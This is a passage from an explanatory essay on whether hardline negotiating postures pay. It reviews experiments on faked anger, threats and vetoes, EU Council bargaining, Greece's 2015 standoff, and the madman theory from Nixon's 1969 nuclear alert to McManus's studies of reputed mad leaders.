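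However, the experiment did not test strong anger well. Sellers rated the anger of buyers in the anger group at an average of only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 8, and 11 of the 37 buyers did not seem angry enough to earn any bonus. A sample of 66 pairs could also miss a moderate effect. The experiment does show that telling someone to act angry does not reliably improve their results.

### What does anger cost after the deal?

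Many agreements leave room for the other side to retaliate later. An employee who resents how salary talks went can work less hard for years, whereas the seller of a house can do little once the buyer has the keys. Adam and Brett's review suggests that researchers usually miss this retaliation, since only 20% of the studies it covered included any interaction after the bargaining.

*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies in which faked anger brought little benefit during the talks and caused lasting trouble afterwards. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *It doesn't pay to play angry when negotiating*, the researchers paid some negotiators a bonus to show anger. Their counterparts' reactions made these negotiators truly angry, and the counterparts more often shirked or broke the agreement when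 they had to carry it out. William Bottom, one of the researchers, says this happened after up to 30% of angry negotiations, which is the highest rate rather than the increase that anger caused.

The retaliation in Jang and Bottom's experiment was much smaller. After agreeing on the software package, the pairs negotiated how the buyer would pay the seller for producing it. Each seller then privately chose how much to invest, from 5,000 points for a 50% chance of a good product to 8,500 points for an 80% chance. A good product was worth 30,000 points and a poor one 10,000.

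Instructing buyers to show anger did not significantly reduce investment through a loss of trust. Jang and Bottom did find an effect when they used the sellers' ratings of the buyer's anger. Each extra point of perceived anger made the buyer seem less benevolent, which was associated with 56 points less investment. That reduces the chance of a good product by about half a percentage point and the project's expected value by about 10 cents. The ratings were also not randomly assigned, so a seller may have judged a greedy buyer to be both angry and unkind.

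Faking anger may also cost negotiators money. Campagna, Mislin and Bottom found in *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust* (2019) that using anger made negotiators feel guilty and less trusted. In one of their studies, participants returned the next day to carry out their agreements and divided a further $50. Washington University in St. Louis reports that those who had expressed anger gave an average of $27.70 to the person they had treated badly, compared with $17.78 to an unaffected counterpart. In another study, negotiators who had expressed anger gave $30.41, while those who had acted happy gave $22.11 and those who had stayed neutral gave $21.13. To come out ahead, the angry negotiators would have had to win concessions worth more than the extra $8 or $9 they gave away.

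Three further studies in *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* link faked anger to lower satisfaction with the negotiation, again because of guilt.

Many people would rather not send angry messages at all. In a second study by Jang and Bottom, 125 business students chose between hypothetical negotiations that differed in the messages they would send and receive and the points they would earn. From these choices, the researchers estimated that students disliked receiving an angry message as much as losing about 11,500 points, and sending one as much as losing about 26,800. The negotiation was worth at most 15,000 points, so the average student would apparently have given up the whole deal to avoid sending an angry message.

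This probably exaggerates how people behave in practice. In the cash experiment, 26 of 37 buyers showed enough anger to earn at least part of a bonus of at most $2.50. But when Jang and Bottom asked 110 adults to recall a real negotiation, most said they had not faked anger at all. They were much more likely to have faked calm. People who show anger in everyday negotiations are therefore unusual, and their results may not indicate what others would gain by copying them.

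### Are calm threats more effective?

A buyer can threaten to walk away explicitly or imply it by getting angry. *Hot or cold* (Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2011) compared anger with explicit threats in three computer experiments. The first showed that anger draws concessions because people perceive a threat in it. In the second, participants played sellers and received either angry or threatening messages from a programmed buyer.

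Threats won more concessions than anger in a study described by Krakovsky (2012) for Stanford's business school. An angry message might complain that the offer was getting on the buyer's nerves, while a threatening one told the seller to "take it or leave it". Out of 16 possible concessions, threats made before the last two rounds won about 15.5, and anger at the same point won a little over 14. Both worked less well when they came earlier, but threats still won more. Margaret Neale, one of the researchers, says people are more likely to dismiss an early threat as posturing.

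Participants also liked the threatening negotiators better than the angry ones and thought they were more poised, meaning confident and in control of their feelings. Neale explains that people may not expect someone to carry out a threat made in anger, whereas a calm person seems to mean it. In the third experiment, threats won more than anger did, even from people who had an attractive alternative.

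This can be reconciled with Schelling's remark that a man who threatens to stab himself is more convincing if his eyes are bloodshot. A buyer who threatens to walk away from an overpriced phone is more believable if he seems sensible, because walking away is the sensible thing to do. The man with the knife needs to seem out of control, because a sensible person wouldn't stab himself over $10.

The researchers counted concessions, and their programmed buyer lost nothing if a threat failed. If a seller refuses a real buyer's "take it or leave it" offer, the buyer must either leave or damage his credibility. Threats can also make it harder to find trades that benefit both sides. Van Kleef describes a 1998 study by De Dreu, Giebels and Van de Vliert in which negotiators who exchanged more threats reached less integrative agreements.

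### Do unpredictable moods win more than steady anger?

Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues tested the effect of switching between emotions in *The advantages of being unpredictable* (2013). In the first experiment, pairs negotiated face to face, and one person in each pair either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. In the second, participants received angry messages, happy messages or a mixture of both from a simulated opponent. In the third, they read about a negotiator who either stayed angry or switched between anger and disappointment. In all three experiments, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator, which the researchers attributed to people feeling less control over the outcome.

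Rice Business' *Crazy Like A Fox* reports that business students in the face-to-face experiment negotiated a joint venture, including how to share profits and manufacturing facilities. The negotiators who showed the emotions followed a script that kept their proposals constant, so their mood swings alone explained the difference. In the second experiment, inconsistent negotiators did better if they ended on a negative note than on a positive one. Sinaceur similarly advises negotiators in INSEAD Knowledge to begin pleasantly, so that the other side relaxes and shares information, and to show anger only near the end.

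The finding applies only to unpredictable moods. The inconsistent negotiators varied their moods but not their demands, so their counterparts always knew what terms were on offer. A negotiator who kept changing his demands might win less, because a concession would no longer bring the deal closer. The negotiators with mixed moods also showed less anger than those with steady moods, and Sinaceur says the mixed moods made them seem nicer. This might explain part of the gain, although the disappointment experiment shows that the second emotion did not have to be a happy one.

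None of these comparisons tested mood swings against a calm threat. Rice Business also reports that the researchers expected mood swings to work best in short dealings and to have little effect on someone with a good competing offer. Much the same limits apply to anger.

### Do binding commitments avoid the problem of bluffing?

When a buyer threatens to leave, the seller can judge whether he means it only from his manner. A binding commitment, such as the bet in Schelling's example, gives her better evidence because it does not depend on how well he can act. Economists have also modelled flexible bargainers who imitate obstinate ones for as long as the other side cannot tell them apart.

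If faking anger fails, a buyer can apologise and raise his offer, though the seller may distrust him. He no longer has that option once he has bound himself to an offer, even if he finds that he has misjudged the seller.

Responders in Chlass and Miettinen's ultimatum game made less use of their power to commit than theory predicted. They may have disliked pressuring the other player, as many people dislike sending angry messages. They may also have feared that a proposer would refuse out of spite.

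Even a fully believable commitment can cause resentment. Faked anger backfires partly because the other side sees it as manipulation, and a seller may see a buyer's deliberate restriction of his own options the same way. She may then decide that refusing him is worth losing $1,000.

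## Do hardliners do better when many parties must agree?

Suppose three siblings own the house from the earlier examples. They can sell it for $17,500, $2,500 more than their standing offer, and they have to agree how to share the extra money. If the sale needs all three signatures, one sibling can demand $1,500 for her signature, and the others may decide that $500 each is better than nothing. If two signatures are enough, the others can take $1,250 each and leave her out.

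A hardliner facing a single opponent risks an impasse. In a group, she also risks the others making a deal without her, which can leave her worse off than an impasse would.

### Does a veto make people tougher?

Economists use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn described in 1989 to compare voting rules. A computer picks one player at random to propose how to divide a sum of money, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the computer picks a proposer again.

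Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, ran a version of this game with 48 Oxford students in groups of three. Each group had £20 to divide and lost 10% of it after every failed round. A player who votes a proposal down gets, on average, a third of the remaining 90%, so a purely selfish player should accept 30% of the original sum. The proposer could therefore keep 70% under majority rule, which requires one other vote, and 40% under unanimity, which requires two.

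In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of this gap exists because unanimity requires more people to say yes. But individual players were also harder to please when they had a veto, rejecting 64% of offers at the predicted share, compared with 48% under majority rule. The rule made no difference to rejection rates for offers above 31%.

Players had a reason to be modest under majority rule, because they could be left out. In the last ten of the 15 games, more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one of the three players nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30%, so a player who refused one offer could count on getting another.

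It is doubtful that players gained by rejecting proposals. Miller and Vanberg could follow only 22 cases in which a player rejected a proposal under unanimity and the group moved to a second round. These players had rejected an average of 28% and were then offered 32%. If that was 32% of the smaller second-round sum, it was worth about 29% of the original sum.

A veto is more valuable when only one person has it. Miller and Vanberg describe a 2010 experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which one member of each group could block any decision. These members received larger shares, whether or not they made the proposal, and their groups took longer to agree.

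### What does a holdout earn?

Some members can hold out because they would do well without a deal. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, tested how much this helps. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, and each failed vote carried a one-in-three chance of ending the talks. If the talks ended this way, each player received a fixed payment, which differed between players. The sum to be divided did not shrink, so under unanimity a player could guarantee at least the fixed payment by rejecting every proposal.

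| Group | Player's payment if talks fail | Average earnings, unanimity | Average earnings, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| First | 20 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| First | 40 | 44.2 | 30.4 |
| Second | 0 (two players) | 12.3 each | 33.1 each |
| Second | 60 | 58.7 | 28.5 |

Under unanimity, the players with the largest fallback payments earned the most. However, those with a fallback payment of 60 tokens earned slightly less than the 60 they could have had by vetoing every offer. In theory they should have earned about 73, their fallback payment plus a third of the 40 tokens that a deal added.

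Under majority rule, the other players avoided those who would receive a payment if talks broke down. When a proposer paid only one of two players with different breakdown payments, he chose the one with the lower payment 85% of the time. Players with a breakdown payment of 60 ended up with less than half that amount. Those with a payment of 40 also earned a little less than their partners, but the difference was not statistically significant.

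Unanimity also cost the groups a lot. In the first group, the share of proposals that passed in the first round was 78% under majority rule and only 30% under unanimity. If *p* is the chance that a proposal passes in any round, the chance of a deal before the talks end is:

chance of a deal = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × 2/3)

This gives 91% under majority rule and 56% under unanimity. The three players' combined earnings fell from 95.3 tokens to 83.7.

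Miller and colleagues call a player "tough" if the experimenters gave him a high fallback, so the word does not refer to a hard posture. They suspect that when players cannot see each other's fallbacks, they will act tough under unanimity to suggest that theirs is high, but will not bother under majority rule. They also describe Harstad's model, in which voters choose who will bargain for them. If a proposal needs a large majority, voters tend to send someone reluctant to change anything. If a small majority is enough, they tend to send someone keen on the project, because he is more likely to be included in the majority.

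Talking can reduce the inefficiency that vetoes cause. In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) found that letting members talk before the vote removed it. The same researchers reported in *Communication in multilateral bargaining* that, under majority rule, talking helped proposers take more, partly because members compete for a place in the winning group. Talking helps less when time is short. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the chance that the talks would end, and groups that needed unanimity still talked for longer.

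In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. They had expected unanimity to raise the failure rate more in larger groups than in small ones, but it did not.

Delay can be worthwhile, however. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) let the sum at stake change over time. When it was likely to grow, majority rule could lead groups to settle too early. Each member of a majority has a reason to take a good share now because she may be left out next time.

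### What happens to governments with extreme positions?

Ministers from the member states bargain over and adopt EU laws in the Council of the European Union. Some decisions need unanimity, while others need only a qualified majority, which is more than half but less than everyone.

Much of the research on who wins there uses a dataset covering 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals from 1999 to 2001. For each issue, experts on the negotiations placed each state's preferred outcome and the final law on a scale from 0 to 100, and rated how much each state cared. Researchers measure a state's bargaining success by how close the final law came to the state's preferred outcome.

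Golub, in *How the European Union does not work*, illustrates this with a dispute over honey labels. The United Kingdom wanted no label of origin (0 on the scale), and Portugal wanted jars to name the region (100). The final rule was at 80, so the UK missed its goal by 80 points and Portugal by 20. Germany, which wanted a rule at 20, missed by 60 but hardly cared about the issue. Golub therefore multiplied each state's distance from the final rule by the issue's importance to that state. Germany's loss became 1,200 (distance 60 × importance 20), less than Portugal's 1,600 (20 × 80).

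Researchers disagree about which states do best. Bailer (2004) distinguished fixed resources, such as votes and economic strength, from those that negotiators can change during a negotiation, and found that success was fairly evenly spread. Arregui and Thomson, in *States' bargaining success in the European Union*, likewise found no clear winners or losers. Golub objected that both studies treated how important an issue was to a state as a possible cause of success but left it out of their measure of success, and that their statistical methods could miss real differences. In his own analysis, small states beat large ones in seven of 44 comparisons, and no large state beat a small one. Cross (2013), in *Everyone's a winner (almost)*, also adjusted for importance and found more winners than losers.

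Studies agree more that extreme positions go with worse results. In Golub's analysis, each additional point of extremity raised a state's weighted loss by about 43 under qualified majority voting and 73 under unanimity. *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, by Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues, examined 39 contested issues from 2010 to 2015 and also found that states with positions near the average did better. But a central position helped most under qualified majority voting, the reverse of Golub's pattern.

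Golub's result seems to contradict the laboratory experiments, where unanimity protected holdouts. The explanation may be that a state can hold an extreme position without having a good alternative to a deal. Suppose the current pollution limit is at 0 on a policy scale and most states want 50. One state wants 100 and another wants 10. Both are far from the average, but the first gains nothing by vetoing a law at 50, because the limit would stay at 0. The second prefers 0 to anything above 20, so it can credibly block the law until the others come down to 20. An average across all extreme states combines those that can benefit from a veto with those that cannot.

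Intervening more often in negotiations does not seem to help either. In an article published by LSE (2013), Cross reports that states that did so ended up further from their goals. He interprets frequent intervention as a sign of discontent, because governments speak up when they are already losing. The finding is therefore weak evidence that speaking up backfires.

### Does the measure penalise extreme states by design?

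Distance scores favour centrists even without any bargaining. If outcomes were drawn at random from a scale of 0 to 100, they would land an average of 25 points away from what a state wanted if its position was 50, and 50 points away if its position was 0 or 100.

The scores can also make a successful bluff look like a failure. Suppose a government wants 70 and honest talks would end at 60. It demands 100 instead and gets 65. The outcome is 5 points from its real goal rather than 10, but a researcher who takes the demand as its real goal will record a miss of 35.

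Researchers who use these scores reply that the recorded positions are mostly sincere. Golub notes that the interviewers compared the answers of several experts. He also cites Thomson's finding that governments' initial positions accurately reflected what they wanted. Lundgren and colleagues add that exaggeration is difficult because governments that meet constantly know each other's interests. This is especially true in finance, where public statistics help reveal those interests. However, Lundgren and colleagues recorded positions when the parties were furthest apart, which is when one would expect the most exaggeration.

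This reply answers the worry about bluffing but not the one about the lottery. It also limits what the scores can show about posture. If the positions are sincere, the research shows that governments with unusual preferences get less of what they want, but not that they would get more by asking for less. If the positions are exaggerated, distance from them is a poor measure of success.

Another objection is that the scores ignore what would have happened without a deal. A government that stops a harmful law from becoming worse may have bargained well even if the result is far from its ideal. Lundgren and colleagues accept that a state can have leverage when its position is close to the outcome if talks fail. They left that outcome out because it was unclear for most of their issues and because earlier models predicted results better without it.

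Häge's *Bargaining power in informal decision-making* avoids the scale by examining whether the positions that governments stated made it into the legal text. The size of the group behind a position was an important factor. This suggests that extreme states do badly at least partly because they are alone, and that a hardliner with allies may do better.

### Do domestic constraints help a negotiator?

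A government may take a tough position because its parliament or voters would reject anything softer. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games, in which a government bargains abroad for a deal that it can also get approved at home.

Suppose one government would accept any outcome of 40 or more and another would accept anything up to 60. If the first government's parliament will reject anything below 55, a deal must fall between 55 and 60, which favours that government. If parliament insists on 65, no deal is possible. The constraint works like one of Schelling's commitments, and parliament's refusal can be sincere. Unlike a good alternative to a deal, though, it doesn't leave the government any better off if talks fail.

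The evidence from Europe gives this idea little support. Lundgren and colleagues list domestic constraints among five possible sources of power and conclude that these sources mattered little in the reform of the eurozone. They also cite Bailer and Schneider (2006) to suggest that the advantage may arise only under special conditions in legislative negotiations.

One reason may be that every government has voters at home. If the second parliament in the example refuses anything above 45 while the first insists on 55, no deal is possible. Majority voting weakens the advantage further, because the other governments can outvote a minister whose parliament will not let her agree.

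### Greece in 2015

In January 2015, Greek voters elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras, who had promised to end the austerity attached to the country's rescue loans. He spent five months negotiating with the other euro countries, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In late June the creditors offered to extend the existing loan programme in return for tax rises, pension cuts and other reforms.

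Early on 27 June, Tsipras called a referendum on the offer and urged voters to reject it. The European Central Bank declined to increase its emergency support for Greek banks, and on 29 June the government closed them and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. The old programme expired the next day, and Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF.

On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the offer. Four days later, Tsipras proposed measures close to those they had rejected. Euro-area leaders reached an outline agreement with him on 13 July after all-night talks, and finance ministers approved the full terms in August.

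| | Creditors' offer, late June | Agreement of July and August |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five months | Three years |
| Loans | About €15.5 billion | Up to €86 billion |
| Target budget balance before interest, 2015 | 1% of GDP | −0.25% |
| 2016 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2017 | 3% | 1.75% |
| 2018 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| State assets | Continued privatisation | A new fund intended to raise €50 billion |

On one reading, the confrontation failed. Greece accepted most of the tax and pension measures it had rejected, agreed to the new fund under outside supervision, and kept its banks closed for three weeks. The leaders promised to consider longer repayment periods for its debt, but they had made a similar promise in 2012, and they ruled out reducing the amount owed.

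The easier budget targets and the much larger loan, which defenders of Tsipras can point to, are hard to credit to the referendum. By August the creditors expected a recession, which would have made the June targets harder to meet. The loan covered three years instead of five months, and up to €25 billion of it was for repairing the banks, which the crisis had weakened further. Greece would probably have needed a third programme even if it had accepted the June offer, so the fair comparison is with the terms it would have got then, which nobody knows.

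Yanis Varoufakis, the finance minister until the day after the vote, has argued that Greece lost because the government gave in too soon. He wanted to prepare a parallel payment system and threaten to impose losses on Greek bonds held by the European Central Bank.

The difference in what each side stood to lose without a deal seems a better explanation. Greece faced the collapse of its banks and a forced exit from the euro, while its creditors feared contagion much less than they had in 2010. By 2015 governments and public institutions held most Greek debt, and the eurozone had a permanent rescue fund. Germany's finance ministry circulated a paper suggesting that Greece might leave the euro for five years. Polls showed that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so the creditors had reason to doubt that the no vote committed Tsipras to leaving. Several creditor countries also needed their parliaments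 to approve new loans.

Varoufakis's plan might have made exit less damaging for Greece or more expensive for its creditors. That could have improved the terms, but it would also have increased the risk of exit, and nobody can tell from this one case by how much.

### When is a hardliner hard to leave out?

A veto gives a member little power if the others can act without it. In December 2011 the British prime minister, David Cameron, refused to support changes to the EU treaties on budget discipline unless he received safeguards for Britain's financial industry. The following March, 25 governments signed a separate treaty without Britain or the safeguards. They could do this because the euro countries' budget rules did not depend on British participation.

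A member is harder to leave out if it controls something the others cannot replace. For example, a climate agreement that omits a large polluter will not stop that country's emissions from warming everyone else. Refusing gives such a member even more power if it can do well without an agreement, like the players with a payment of 60 under unanimity.

Hungary's dispute with the rest of the EU over aid to Ukraine shows how other parties can weaken a veto by preparing an alternative. In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked a €50 billion package that needed unanimous support. The other 26 governments discussed ways to raise the money without Hungary. On 1 February 2024 Orbán agreed to the package in return for a yearly debate on the aid. He had asked for a yearly vote, which would have let him block the aid again.

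He may have gained more before he used the veto. The day before the December summit, the European Commission released about €10 billion in EU funds that it had withheld from Hungary. Critics called this a payment for his cooperation, while the Commission said Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence.

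## Do leaders thought to be mad get more?

The madman theory claims that a leader gains leverage by seeming irrational or indifferent to the consequences of conflict. A government threatened with war cannot go around its opponent, the way the other EU governments could weaken Hungary's veto by planning to fund Ukraine without it. The threatened government has to judge whether the leader making the threat means it. If a war would ruin his own country too, he probably doesn't, so he might do better if others thought him mad.

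### How madness could make a threat believable

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, set out the theory in two lectures in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of the first lecture, presents coercion as a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish resistance or accept it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener as well, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat.

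But the victim may give in even if it thinks the threat is probably empty. Suppose that giving up a border town would cost it 1 unit and a war would cost it 200. It does better to give up the town if:

chance of war × 200 > 1

So a chance of war above 0.5% is enough.

Ellsberg described two ways to be "convincingly mad" in the second lecture, *The Political Uses of Madness*, which the political scientist Roseanne McManus quotes in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. A leader can be unpredictable, so that his opponent thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". In the example, that is enough to win the town but nothing worth more than 2 units. Or he can be consistent and rational but want unusual things. If he doesn't mind war, or will accept nothing less than total victory, his opponent may be almost certain that he will attack, so he could demand far more than a town.

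Schelling made a similar point with his example of the man who threatens to stab himself, but unlike Ellsberg, he did not distinguish between kinds of madness.

Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, not as advice. He also doubted that Richard Nixon, the president most associated with the theory, got it from him.

### Nixon's threats over Vietnam

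H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, recalled in a 1978 memoir that Nixon had used the phrase "Madman Theory" to him. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, could not be restrained when angry and had his hand on the nuclear button. He predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

Nixon had been vice president under Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear warning to China had helped end the Korean War in 1953. According to the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023), State Department staff looked for a record of this warning in 1965 and found only vague messages that China might have understood as a nuclear threat. Nixon may therefore have based his strategy on a success that never happened.

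When Nixon took office in January 1969, American and North Vietnamese negotiators were already meeting in Paris. He wanted both countries to withdraw their troops from South Vietnam. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to frighten North Vietnam, or to frighten its main arms supplier, the Soviet Union, into pressuring the North.

They began with a bluff in the spring, when the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines to make North Vietnam expect a blockade of its main port, Haiphong. When this failed, Nixon warned North Vietnam through a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, that he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris talks had produced no solution by 1 November.

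Kissinger's staff planned an attack, known as Duck Hook, to back up the deadline. The plan began as a mining operation and grew to include bombing. A September paper listed two options for using nuclear weapons, one against mountain passes into Laos and one against railways to China.

Nixon abandoned the attack in October. Protesters had planned huge demonstrations for mid-October and mid-November, and he feared a "massive adverse reaction" if he escalated the war between the two protests. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had also warned that the US could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days under a similar military plan without achieving decisive results.

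### The secret nuclear alert

Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert instead. From 13 to 30 October, the armed forces kept more bombers ready to fly, sent extra missile submarines to sea and followed Soviet merchant ships on their way to Haiphong. Suri's *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* describes how 18 B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons took off on 27 October and flew for 18 hours, refuelling in the air near the polar ice cap.

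The alert was an odd way to seem mad. Burr and Kimball (2002) explain in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* that the White House wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the preparations without finding them alarming, and wanted the American public and allies not to notice at all. The commanders who carried out the orders did not know their purpose. After the alert, General Earle Wheeler, the country's most senior military officer, wrote that he could not easily judge its success because its objectives were unknown.

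Historians still disagree about those objectives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. Nixon may have wanted to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China's nuclear facilities. The two countries were in a border conflict, and American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike.

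The evidence for Vietnam seems stronger. The military was ordered to prepare for "any eventuality on or about 1 November", which was Nixon's deadline for North Vietnam. During the alert, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger was sending signals around the world to try to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese. More than 35 years later, Kissinger told Suri that the aim was to back up American threats and push the Soviets for help in Vietnam, although he denied there was a madman theory. Nixon could have had both aims.

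### Did Moscow or Hanoi give way?

The Soviets noticed at least part of the alert. Burr and Kimball cite a report from Wheeler that the Soviet navy had seen American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also asked to meet Nixon, which Kissinger optimistically took as a "big break" on Vietnam. But near the end of the alert, the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern.

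According to the National Security Archive, the alert had no effect on Soviet policy towards Vietnam or on North Vietnam's position in Paris. Nixon's deadline of 1 November passed without the attack he had threatened. He turned to a slower strategy of withdrawing American troops while strengthening the South Vietnamese army.

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that the alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. Officials and commanders resisted some of the president's orders, followed others only in part, and carried out others more vigorously when this suited their own organisations. A leader who tries to appear slightly out of control may therefore lose some control over his forces.

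The alert also nearly overlapped with High Heels, an annual exercise in which officials rehearsed nuclear war. Intelligence officers worried that the Soviets might intercept a practice message ordering the use of nuclear weapons while real bombers were preparing to fly. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

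The episode shows that pretending to be mad can fail, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when others believe the act, because no Soviet source has yet shown that leaders in Moscow knew about the alert, let alone thought Nixon was irrational.

Kissinger had also given the Soviets reason to doubt that Nixon would risk a nuclear war over who governed South Vietnam. In May 1969 he told Dobrynin that Nixon would accept any political system there if a "fairly reasonable interval" followed the peace agreement.

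### McManus's four kinds of madness

McManus argues that the question of whether madness helps is too broad, because people call leaders mad for different reasons. She classifies these leaders by what their opponents expect them to do, whether or not the opponents are right.

Following Ellsberg, she separates leaders with extreme preferences from those who sometimes act without weighing the consequences, perhaps in a rage. She then asks whether the madness appears only over particular issues or provocations (situational) or all the time (dispositional). She thinks that extreme preferences on a single issue help a leader most, that losing his temper when provoked may help somewhat, and that being generally fanatical or erratic does harm.

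A threat works only if the opponent also believes the promise that comes with it. A leader who says he will attack unless he gets a province implies that he won't attack if he gets it. An opponent who thinks he is fanatical about everything will believe the threat but not the promise. This is a commitment problem, meaning that the leader cannot bind himself to keep a promise he will later want to break.

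The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. A war now would cost the target 100 units. A war after a concession would cost it 120, because the concession would have made the leader stronger. The most that the target should give up is therefore:

100 × chance of war if it refuses − 120 × chance of war if it yields

| How the target sees the leader | Chance of war if it refuses | Chance of war if it yields | Most it should give up |
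|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| Fanatical about one issue | 95% | 5% | 89 |
| Impulsive when provoked | 30% | 5% | 24 |
| Fanatical about everything | 95% | 80% | −1 |
| Erratic at any time | 40% | 35% | −2 |

A leader who is fanatical about everything makes threats as believable as those of a leader who is fanatical about a single issue. But the target has no reason to give him anything, because yielding hardly reduces the risk of war and makes a later war worse. The target may even prefer to attack him before he gets stronger.

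The result depends on how much a concession would strengthen the leader. If a later war also cost 100, the target could give up to 15 units to the leader who is fanatical about everything and up to 5 to the erratic one. General madness should therefore hurt a leader most when he demands territory or weapons he could use in the next conflict. It should matter less when he demands an apology or a payment too small to affect the balance of power.

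### Hitler in 1938

McManus's example of a leader who seemed fanatical about one issue is Adolf Hitler during the crisis over the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. In early September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on a man who was "half mad". But after meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet he had seen no signs of insanity. He thought Hitler had a fixed goal and would certainly go to war for it.

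Hitler also assured Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want to rule people who weren't German. Chamberlain repeated this view to his colleagues, and other senior officials shared it. Britain and France then agreed at Munich to let Germany take the territory.

Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win support for the agreement. McManus replies that Chamberlain would have needed to exaggerate only if his colleagues cared whether Hitler would stop there. It is harder to tell how much Hitler's apparent madness contributed, because the British dreaded another war for many other reasons.

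Later events fit her theory. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and most of the remaining Czech lands, where most people were not German. Britain soon promised to defend Poland, and declared war when Germany invaded it that September. Hitler's threats were at least as believable as they had been a year earlier, but Britain no longer trusted his promises.

McManus uses the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev as the example of an impulsive leader. His threats over Berlin worried the British enough that they considered concessions, but did not sway the Americans.

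### Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi

President George W. Bush called Saddam Hussein a madman, but intelligence analysts did not think Saddam was irrational. A British assessment in 2002 described him as "a judicious political calculator" with a taste for risk and a distorted view of costs and benefits. According to McManus, Bush's officials thought Saddam would always want more power, whatever he was offered. This made them more inclined to believe that he was developing weapons of mass destruction and could not be deterred from using them. When Saddam let weapons inspectors return in late 2002, the officials did not trust the concession, and the United States invaded the following March.

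Bill Clinton's administration had also dealt with Saddam and believed it could contain him. A leader's reputation for madness therefore depends partly on who is judging him, which makes it hard for him to control. Much of the evidence about the Bush administration's views comes from memoirs its members wrote after the invasion, when they had a reason to present Saddam as impossible to deal with.

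American officials thought the Libyan leader Muammar al-Qaddafi was liable to act erratically at any time. President Ronald Reagan called him "flaky" and a barbarian, and the defence secretary repeated rumours that a venereal disease gave him bouts of madness. In 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin discotheque, American aircraft attacked Libya. One target was a barracks that contained Qaddafi's home, and the White House had prepared a statement to release if he died.

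McManus takes this as evidence that officials wanted to remove Qaddafi because they thought they could not influence him. But Reagan also said the attack would give Qaddafi reasons to change his behaviour, which makes sense only if Qaddafi could respond to incentives. In the early 2000s, Qaddafi gave up terrorism and his weapons programmes, so his opponents had probably been wrong to think him beyond persuasion. His reputation may still have harmed him in 1986, because it made an attempt on his life seem reasonable.

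These cases show how a reputation for madness can work, but they are a weak test of whether it wins concessions. McManus chose four leaders who fitted her categories, and she presents the cases as a check on whether her theory is plausible. Hitler and Khrushchev were making demands, while Saddam and Qaddafi were mostly resisting American ones. The Saddam and Qaddafi cases therefore show that a frightening reputation can invite attack, but not that it made the two leaders' own demands less successful.

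### What happens across many disputes?

McManus tested the theory on a larger scale in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021). She used news reports to measure how mad other people thought each leader was, then compared leaders in 742 militarised disputes between 1986 and 2010. In a militarised dispute, at least one state threatens, displays or uses force.

Leaders with strong reputations for madness were more likely to face challenges from other states, and their opponents were more likely to resist them. A slight reputation for madness helped in some crises. A separate analysis covered 40 compellent threats, which are meant to make an opponent change what it is doing. Opponents never complied when the leader had a reputation for madness, compared with 13% of the time for other leaders.

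The gap in compliance could easily be due to chance. If ten of the 40 threats had come from leaders with such reputations, for example, all ten would still fail about a quarter of the time if the true success rate were 13%. The low rate for everyone else also suggests that leaders usually fail to get their way with these threats, whatever others think of their sanity.

The link between reputation and resistance is harder to dismiss, but resistance could partly cause the reputation. Journalists may be more likely to call a leader mad once he is in conflict with other countries. Leaders with this reputation may also make more ambitious demands, which their opponents would resist from anyone. McManus could not assign reputations at random, the way experimenters can assign angry messages.

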